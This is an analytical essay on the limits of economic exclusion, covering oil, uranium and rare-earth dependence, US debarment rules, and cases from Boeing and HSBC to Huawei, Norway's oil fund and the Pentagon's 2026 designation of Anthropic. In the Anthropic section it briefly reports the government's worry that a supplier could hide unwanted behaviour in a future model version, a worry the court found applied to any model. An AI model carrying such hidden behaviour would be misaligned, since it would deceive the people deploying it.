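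Oil was the obvious reason for caution, though Saudi Arabia's importance went somewhat beyond its share of world production, which was a little over a tenth. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many sellers to be controlled from any single point. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates held most of the world's spare capacity, wells that could start pumping within weeks. Private companies rarely leave such wells idle, so few other countries could quickly replace lost Russian oil in 2022.

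Biden went to Jeddah in July 2022, about 18 months into his presidency, and greeted the crown prince with a fist bump. The visit brought very little oil. In August, Saudi Arabia and its partners in the OPEC+ group of exporters agreed to a tiny increase in production, and in October they announced a cut of two million barrels a day. Biden promised consequences, but no serious ones followed. In November his administration told an American court that the crown prince, by then also prime minister, had immunity from a lawsuit over the killing. Biden kept the visa bans and withheld offensive weapons until August 2024.

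When Trump received the crown prince at the White House in November 2025, he dismissed the intelligence assessment, said he would sell Saudi Arabia F-35 fighters and named the country a major non-NATO ally. The kingdom was useful in several ways. The crown prince raised a promise of Saudi investment to $1 trillion, and Washington hoped the kingdom would recognise Israel. Trump had also never wanted to isolate Saudi Arabia. Oil was fairly cheap at the time, so a shortage can't explain the welcome.

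An oil shortage has also helped countries under far heavier sanctions. Fishman reports that after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil. To hold down fuel prices, the United States was in effect helping to fund a country it was fighting.

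### Whether dependence invites its own replacement

One objection is that strategic importance only postpones exclusion. A government that discovers it depends on a hostile supplier will pay for alternatives, and can cut the supplier off once they are ready. Farrell and Newman similarly argued that states which fear being cut off will try to leave or rebuild the networks they rely on. Russian gas is the best example. Its share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to about 19 percent in 2024, and the EU has legislated to end the rest by late 2027.

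Progress on enriched uranium has been slower. American plants can produce about 4.3 million SWU a year, while the country's reactors need about 15.6 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Odesa newspaper *Slovo*. American capacity would have to grow by about three-quarters to replace all of Russia's 2025 deliveries. The Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion in January 2026 to expand it, and one of the recipients, Centrus Energy, signed its $900 million contract in July. Large new production lines are unlikely before the end of the decade. Orano is also enlarging its French plant and plans the first output for 2028, so the waivers may well end before enough new capacity exists.

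Capstone's *Graham Russia Sanctions Bill* mentions that Centrus also resells Russian uranium under the waivers. The company needs something to sell until it can make its own, so one of the firms building the substitute has a reason to want the waivers extended.

Europe has moved faster in some respects. The Insider reports that Russia's share of the EU's enriched uranium fell from 38 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2024. Ukraine, whose Soviet-designed reactors once ran mainly on Russian fuel, has switched to fuel from the American company Westinghouse. It had begun testing that fuel well before 2022 and had a stronger motive to switch than any other country.

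Japan has the longest record of trying to reduce its dependence on China for rare earths. After the 2010 dispute, it financed the Australian producer Lynas, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Its dependence fell substantially over the following decade, from around 90 percent to around 60 percent, but China still supplied most of its rare earths.

Countries outside China refined only 9 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024. In 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce separated dysprosium and terbium commercially. MP Materials, the main American producer, roughly doubled its output of refined neodymium and praseodymium that year, from about 1,300 tonnes. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for ten years, nearly double the market price at the time. Without such guarantees, Chinese producers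 could undercut new refineries at any time. China has also restricted exports of processing equipment, which slows construction of the refineries.

A country imposing sanctions can weaken its target's leverage without replacing everything the target supplies. Fishman argues that the United States only has to diversify its rare-earth supply enough to break China's monopoly. A modest refinery that can expand in an emergency, plus a year or two of stocks, would make a threat to withhold rare earths much less frightening. By that standard, the United States could be fairly safe within a few years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate of two years looks optimistic, though, because a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production.

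### How long protection lasts

Dependence encourages customers to find substitutes, but the time this takes varies enormously. American factories quadrupled their production of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak of Covid-19, so China's hold on that market protected it for only a few months. Enrichment plants and refineries take much longer to build. A supplier's protection depends on whether replacing it takes longer than its customers can last without it. If new enrichment plants took three years and no other country had fuel to spare, American reactor operators would need about 9.8 million SWU in stock, or more than seven months of national demand, to stop buying from Russia today.

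A hub in a network should be harder to replace than a factory. One government can pay for a refinery, but a new payment system is of little use until many banks join it. China opened its own bank payment system in 2015, and about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. Fishman sees it as China's insurance against losing access to the dollar, and doubts that it seriously threatens the dollar's position.

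Substitution also requires a buyer who will keep paying for the more expensive option after the crisis has passed, and private companies seldom do. American utilities bought a larger share of their uranium enrichment from Russia in 2025 than in 2015, even though Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had made the risk clear. A fixed end date such as January 2028 helps because investors in new plants can expect customers, but only if they believe Congress won't extend the waivers.

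Customers' dependence protects a supplier, but cutting them off can end that protection sooner. Russia cut off many European gas customers in 2022, and within three years the EU had replaced more than half of its Russian gas. Rosatom, by contrast, mostly kept delivering nuclear fuel, and many of its Western customers kept buying it.

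## Excluding large companies

Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, so foreign governments can refuse its fuel but no foreign court can dissolve it. Most large companies are easier targets. A company has no army or UN veto, and it exists under the law of some country, whose government can fine it, bar it from public contracts, withdraw its licences or ask a court to wind it up. That government can do all this without a coalition or a UN vote. Foreign governments can also forbid their own firms to trade with the company.

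A company also has more ways to give in than a state does. It can dismiss its managers, sell a division or let an outside monitor inspect its books. Rusal, for example, got off the sanctions list when its owner gave up control. If a company fails, its factories, patents and staff usually go to somebody else.

Excluding a large company is difficult because much of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. Employees lose their jobs, shareholders lose savings and customers lose a supplier. Most of these people are foreign if the company is, but when a government excludes one of its own country's largest companies, they are voters, and the government itself may be the customer with the most to lose.

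### Suspension and debarment in the United States

The US federal government spends around $750 billion a year on contracts, so losing its business would seriously harm many companies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) gives agencies two ways to exclude a company. Debarment bars it from new federal contracts for a set period. Suspension bars it temporarily while an investigation or court case continues. Agencies may use either one only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

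The Trump administration rewrote the FAR in 2025 but left the debarment procedure largely intact. According to the National Law Review, the new text took effect through "model deviations", which each agency adopted for itself. Formal rulemaking began only in June 2026, and the law firm Wiley, in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, expected the last batch of proposals before the end of the year. The June batch, which the SBA Office of Advocacy lists for small businesses, did not include Part 9, which covers debarment.

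*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of Part 9, leaves the decision to a "suspending and debarring official" in each agency, who needs a ground to exclude a company. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, bid-rigging, tax evasion or a similar offence is enough. Without one, the official can act if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the company seriously breached a contract, owes overdue taxes or knowingly failed to report fraud. The official can also act on any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility". The rewrite adds a ground for breaking a contract clause on discrimination in diversity programmes.

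Present responsibility means that the government can trust the company now, whatever it did before. Once the official has established a ground for exclusion, the company has to prove its present responsibility. The official considers, for example, whether the company reported the misconduct itself, repaid the money, disciplined those involved and improved its controls. A large company can do most of this quickly, but a small firm cannot easily dismiss an owner who committed the fraud. That is probably one reason large contractors are seldom shut out for long. IBM's suspension in 2008, for example, lasted about a week.

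The official must send the company written notice with reasons, and the company has 30 days to reply. The exclusion begins with the notice, before the company can answer. If the company raises a genuine dispute about the facts, it can usually bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. If it doesn't, the official has 45 days to decide after the record closes. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement*, a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2025, clarified that the record closes when the time to reply runs out, so a simple case should take about 75 days.

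Debarment should generally last no more than three years, and the official cannot extend it based on the same facts alone. Suspension requires less proof, and an indictment is enough. A suspension must end after 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for an extension, unless legal proceedings have begun by then.

Both measures apply across the executive branch and to every division of the company, but the official can limit them to particular divisions. Agencies may let existing contracts run. Other contractors may still buy the company's off-the-shelf products, though larger subcontracts for anything else need a compelling reason. An agency head can also make an exception for the agency by stating in writing the compelling reasons for continuing to deal with the company. (The supply chain statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic are separate from this procedure.)

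These exceptions are consistent with the purpose of protecting the government, since it is harmed when an agency can't buy fuel or rockets. But they require officials to judge how easily they could replace a company as well as how far they can trust it, which favours the companies the government depends on most. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP, a major supplier of fuel to the Pentagon, from new contracts in November 2012. BP's existing contracts continued, and the agency lifted the suspension after less than 16 months.

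### Boeing's rockets

In 1998 Boeing won most of the launches in a new US Air Force rocket programme, beating Lockheed Martin. The Air Force later found that Boeing had held about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition, enough to give it great insight into Lockheed's costs and prices. Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* adds that Boeing took about four years to hand over all the documents.

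On 24 July 2003 the U.S. Air Force suspended three Boeing business units and three former employees. Its announcement, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, applied the suspension to those units "regardless of where they fall in any Boeing reorganization", so Boeing could not avoid the suspension by moving the work to another division. The rest of the company, including its military aircraft business, could still bid for contracts.

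The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed. (Satellite Today's *Air Force Lifts Boeing Rocket Suspension* (2005) reports that Boeing's launches were cut from 20 to 12, a difference of eight.) The Air Force let Lockheed prepare a launch pad in California, where until then only Boeing could have launched the new rockets. It could punish Boeing this heavily because it had paid for two rival rockets.

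Even so, the Air Force needed Boeing for some work. U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* reports that the Air Force disqualified Boeing from three further launches but gave it a fourth while the suspension was in force. Peter Teets, the under secretary of the Air Force, explained that no other provider could then meet that mission's requirements.

The Air Force had intended its suspension of Boeing to last 60 to 90 days, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. It lasted almost 20 months, ending on 4 March 2005, and Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* calls it the longest for a major defence contractor. It could exceed the usual 18-month limit, presumably because prosecutors had charged former Boeing employees in 2003.

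Teets justified ending the suspension by saying that Boeing had reformed and that it was imperative to have two proven launch systems. The conditions were mild. Boeing had to spend $1.9 million over three years on an outside ethics monitor, according to SpaceNews' *U.S. Air Force Lifts Boeing Suspension With Conditions*. It could then compete for the next 18 to 24 launches, which the Air Force did not plan to award until early 2006.

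So Boeing lost a lot of work but returned in time for the next round. In 2006 it paid $615 million to settle the government's claims over the documents and a separate hiring scandal. That December Boeing and Lockheed combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Air Force still had two rockets, but it now bought both from the same company, and for almost a decade it had no real alternative for its most important satellites.

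### SpaceX

Elon Musk's SpaceX broke ULA's near-monopoly and then became hard to replace itself. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump suggested that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies.

Within days, the government began reviewing SpaceX's contracts. On 9 June, an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The stated aim was to find waste, but the people who spoke to Reuters described preparations for possible retaliation against Musk, according to Fox Business' *White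 House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*, which put the contracts at about $22 billion.

The officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA, according to *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (Semafor, 2025), which cites the same Wall Street Journal story. The scorecards are not public, so this finding rests on unnamed sources, but it is plausible. *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin win $13 billion in Pentagon launch contracts* (Johnson, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Pentagon awarded over $13 billion of its most sensitive launches to SpaceX, ULA and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. SpaceX got 28 of the 54 missions. The Pentagon had approved ULA's new rocket for such missions only that March, and Blue Origin's had flown once. NASA had no working American spacecraft other than SpaceX's to carry astronauts to the International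 Space Station, because Boeing's capsule had returned from its first crewed flight without its crew.

Quarrelling with the president is not a ground for debarment, but the government did not need one to cancel SpaceX's contracts. Most federal contracts let an agency terminate them for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as it pays for work already done. The main obstacle was therefore practical. Musk could also walk away more easily than most contractors, since he expected NASA to provide only about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's $15.5 billion revenue that year. On the day of Trump's threat, he said SpaceX would begin decommissioning the spacecraft that NASA used, but he took this back within hours.

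### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Criminal charges can do more damage than the loss of government contracts. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide and was one of five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose accounts it had approved. The GSA suspended it from new federal contracts the next day, and hundreds of clients left. A jury convicted the firm in June, and at the end of August it stopped auditing listed companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then Andersen had only a few hundred employees left.

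Andersen came closer to being a pariah than almost any other large company. Businesses pay for an audit partly so that investors will trust their accounts, so a client that stayed with Andersen risked looking suspect itself. Clients could also leave easily, because the other four big accounting firms were ready to take them on and hire Andersen's staff. It is less certain that the charges destroyed the firm, because some clients had left before the indictment and Enron's investors were already suing Andersen for enormous sums.

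Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million, and the prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it met their conditions. Many people thought the prosecutors were reluctant to leave the country with only three large firms.

The agreement with KPMG was a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them after a set period if the company meets certain conditions. HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, received one in December 2012. It admitted that its poor controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million, and that it had handled payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, including Iran. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted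 a monitor for five years. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017.

Lanny Breuer, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, defended the agreement by citing the harm that a prosecution might do to innocent people and the banking system. He had grounds for concern, because US regulators have to consider closing a bank that is convicted of money laundering. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that the department's leaders had overruled lawyers who wanted to prosecute. British officials had also warned US officials that charges could cause a wider financial disaster.

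In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined whether HSBC's treatment was typical. He collected 255 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012, along with records of more than 2,000 companies convicted in roughly the same period. Most of the convicted companies were small, while large listed companies were much more common among those with agreements. About half of the agreements included no criminal fine, and in about two-thirds, prosecutors charged no employees.

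These figures show that large companies get gentler treatment, but not that size is the reason. Prosecutors reward companies that investigate themselves and cooperate, and large companies can afford to do both. One of Garrett's complaints is that it is hard to check what the companies gave in return, because judges hardly supervised the agreements and prosecutors often explained them poorly.

A conviction is also probably less likely to destroy a company than prosecutors feared. In 2013 the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff used Garrett's data to follow the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was not in this sample because it was a partnership. Prosecutors may also have spared the companies most likely to collapse, so the finding doesn't prove that HSBC would have survived a conviction.

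Later cases suggest that it might have. BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and paid almost $9 billion, but it kept its American licences and lost only the right to handle certain dollar payments for a year. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and paid about $3 billion, and a regulator stopped its American retail banks from growing. In such cases, prosecutors and regulators agree on the consequences of a plea before the bank enters it. This lets them convict a very large bank without excluding it from banking.

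### ZTE and Huawei

A government has less reason to protect a foreign company, but that company's own government may protect it. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. The Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. In mid-April 2018 the department imposed a seven-year denial order, which barred anyone from supplying ZTE with American goods, software or technology.

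ZTE had about 75,000 employees but could not make its products without American chips and software. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped. Four days later Trump wrote that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time.

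Under an agreement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted for ten years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the order on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress settled for banning federal purchases of ZTE and Huawei equipment. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in 2018, largely because of the fine, and made a profit again in 2019.

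The United States could have destroyed ZTE but chose not to, because China wanted the company to survive and had things to offer in return. American dependence on ZTE mattered little, since its suppliers and customers in the United States would have managed without it.

Huawei, also a Chinese equipment maker, was more than five times as large. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. This was weaker than a denial order. Huawei could still buy many foreign-made products containing a little American technology, and it had built up large stocks of parts. Its annual reports show that revenue rose for two more years before falling.

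| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 |
| 2019 | 859 |
| 2020 | 891 |
| 2021 | 637 |
| 2022 | 642 |
| 2023 | 704 |
| 2024 | 862 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, after the United States tightened its rules in 2020 to cover chips made anywhere in the world with American tools or software. The change cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. Part of the drop came from selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which could no longer get chips as part of Huawei. By 2024 revenue was almost back to its peak. Huawei had moved into car technology and AI chips, and in 2023 it had released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

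Huawei's recovery depended on its home market. China provided about 52 percent of the company's revenue in 2018 and about 71 percent in 2024. Huawei has lost much of its business abroad and still can't buy the most advanced chips, but a company with over a billion potential customers at home can survive large losses elsewhere.

American licences also helped. According to documents released by congressional Republicans in 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers in about six months. Not all of those sales took place, but the figure shows how much American companies stood to lose. In 2024 the department withdrew some of the remaining licences, including Intel's and Qualcomm's.

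Other exemptions protected Huawei's customers in the United States. Small rural carriers had bought its equipment because it was cheap, and they needed software updates to keep their networks running. Five days after announcing the restrictions, the Commerce Department issued a 90-day general licence for such support. It renewed the licence several times before letting it expire in August 2020.

Removing the equipment took much longer. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in small carriers' networks, but the eligible costs came to about $5 billion. The first payments covered only about 40 percent of each carrier's costs, and some carriers said they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress approved the remaining $3.1 billion in December 2024. Huawei had a tiny share of the American market, but replacing its equipment was expensive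 because it was already on the towers and carriers had to keep service running while crews took it down.

### Norway's oil fund

Investors can exclude a company by refusing to own its shares. The best-known investor to do so is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas income abroad. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Its independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions to the central bank's board. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report, notes that the board usually agreed.

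The fund has excluded large companies too, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Airbus for helping to make nuclear weapons. It excluded Walmart, then one of the world's largest companies, from 2006 to 2019 over its treatment of workers, and the American ambassador complained. None of these companies suffered much, because other investors buy the shares the fund sells. Exclusion therefore mainly expresses disapproval, which other investors may not share.

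In August 2025 the fund announced that it had sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department objected. The Council planned to look next at technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, because of their work for the Israeli government. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the rules had to change so that the fund would not be forced to sell its shares in those three, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025).

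On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions from the country's oil fund, with the governing Labour Party voting against its usual allies (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). Three days later the government appointed a committee to review the rules. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) called the review necessary to safeguard the fund.

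Stoltenberg's argument was about how much of the fund a few companies now make up. Ten companies, mostly American technology firms, account for more than 20 percent of the value of its shares. If companies that make up a share w of a portfolio return g percentage points more in a year than the portfolio as a whole, leaving them out costs:

Cost = w × g / (1 − w)

With w at 8 percent and g at 10 points, the cost is about 0.87 points, or almost $9 billion for every $1 trillion in shares. These numbers are illustrative, and the fund would gain by the same formula if the companies did worse than the rest. But the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending, so a finance minister has good reason to avoid such a large bet. Excluding Caterpillar was far less risky because the company was a much smaller part of the portfolio.

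In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said the technology shares had never been in danger and that the decision "had no root in reality". If she was right, parliament suspended the whole system over a recommendation that the Council would not have made. American pressure would then be a more natural explanation. Over half the fund's money is invested in the United States, but the government denies that fear of upsetting Washington was the motive.

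NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* warned that a large enough company now seemed shielded from divestment whatever it did. This is close to Geldenhuys's argument about major powers, but the protection works differently. The fund owned so much of companies such as Microsoft that selling would have put the fund itself at risk. Nobody feared that Microsoft would retaliate or that its customers would suffer. Parliament stopped all new exclusions at once, so it also protected smaller companies that nobody had been worried about.

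The fund excluded no company on ethical grounds in the following year. Under the Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, the Council on Ethics tells the fund's managers about companies they might try to influence as shareholders. The Council used to publish its reasons after the fund sold a company's shares, and other investors relied on those reasons. Its risk assessments are now confidential, according to its publication *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

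The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed ending the Council's right to recommend exclusions but letting it continue to assess the risk of serious violations. The committee also proposed allowing investment in nuclear weapons makers based in allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which could bring Boeing and Lockheed Martin back into the fund. *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*, a Swedish report from Realtid, mentions the committee's warning that other countries may see ethical exclusions as political and take countermeasures against Norway.

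The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, called the changes a dramatic weakening of the fund's "ethical compass". ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that he promised to resign if the government adopts them. The government plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027, and parliament is expected to vote in the middle of that year. Until then, the Council can recommend that the fund readmit excluded companies, but not that it exclude more.

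## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a contract term. The label normally goes to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Boeing, HSBC and ZTE, by contrast, had all broken rules before the US government acted against them. The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts. By the end of September it had won one case and lost the other.

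### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop it.

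In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

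The government argued that laws, courts and elected leaders determine what the US military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes some of that authority without answering to voters. It also argued that commanders might find a tool unavailable for a legal mission. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, so it was objecting to the principle of a supplier setting such limits.

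The Pentagon also had specific complaints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

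Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law offered limited protection. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In a disagreement like this, the buyer usually goes elsewhere. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but the department had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the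 restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to fill national defence orders. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

### What the government announced

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

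Hegseth's post announced a very broad secondary exclusion. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also work for the Pentagon, would have had to drop one of the two customers.

The letters Anthropic received on 4 March were much narrower than Hegseth's order. They covered the use of its products in the department's own procurement, including through subcontractors, but not a contractor's unrelated business. The next day the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into defence contracts. The department never withdrew Hegseth's order, but its lawyers later conceded in court that he had no authority to issue it.

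They also argued that, for that reason, nobody should have taken the post literally. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon can choose its contractors and could quietly stop hiring any that ignored the secretary. Companies seem to have seen the same danger. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. This evidence comes from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not rebut it.

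Agencies also began acting on Trump's order immediately. The State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", the Treasury stopped using Claude within a week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. None of these decisions depended on the supply chain statutes, which Hegseth had not yet used when the first agencies acted.

The administration had less success in persuading others that Anthropic was disreputable. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Defending a pariah normally draws disapproval, and these supporters evidently expected little, though people who file such briefs are not a representative sample of the public.

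### The two statutes

In 2010, Congress passed the law that is now section 3252 of Title 10, out of concern that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on it or disrupt it.

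Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which other measures he considered and why he rejected them. The section gives him no power over other agencies, or over contractors whose work does not involve these systems. A supplier can challenge his decision in federal district court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco.

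Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to agency heads across the government and applies to information technology generally. It defines the risk as the possibility that a person, not necessarily an adversary, may sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. The agency head must again find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, but an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

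Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the statute as rarely used. Challenges to it must be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the D.C. Circuit generally cannot hear other claims until a lower court has decided them. Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

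### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which protects the likely winner of a case until the court decides it. Her opinion, reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, calls the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

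In her final ruling on 27 August, the judge at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every issue. She did so without a trial because the parties did not dispute the important facts.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin relied on the officials' own words to find that motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

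The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the department cleared and praised the company. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

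This part of her reasoning is the most open to argument, because Anthropic was refusing the term and criticising the government at the same time. Hegseth's ultimatum demanded that the company accept a contract term, not that it stop talking. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why every military contractor was ordered to stop dealing with Anthropic or why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude.

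Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with technical evidence, which the government did not contest, that a model does not change once the department has installed it and that Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the department and its cloud providers have tested it.

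The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This is harder to rule out because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. But that applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Lin thought the only remaining basis for the designation was the department's distrust of Anthropic. She held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term.

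The procedural mistakes were less debatable. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

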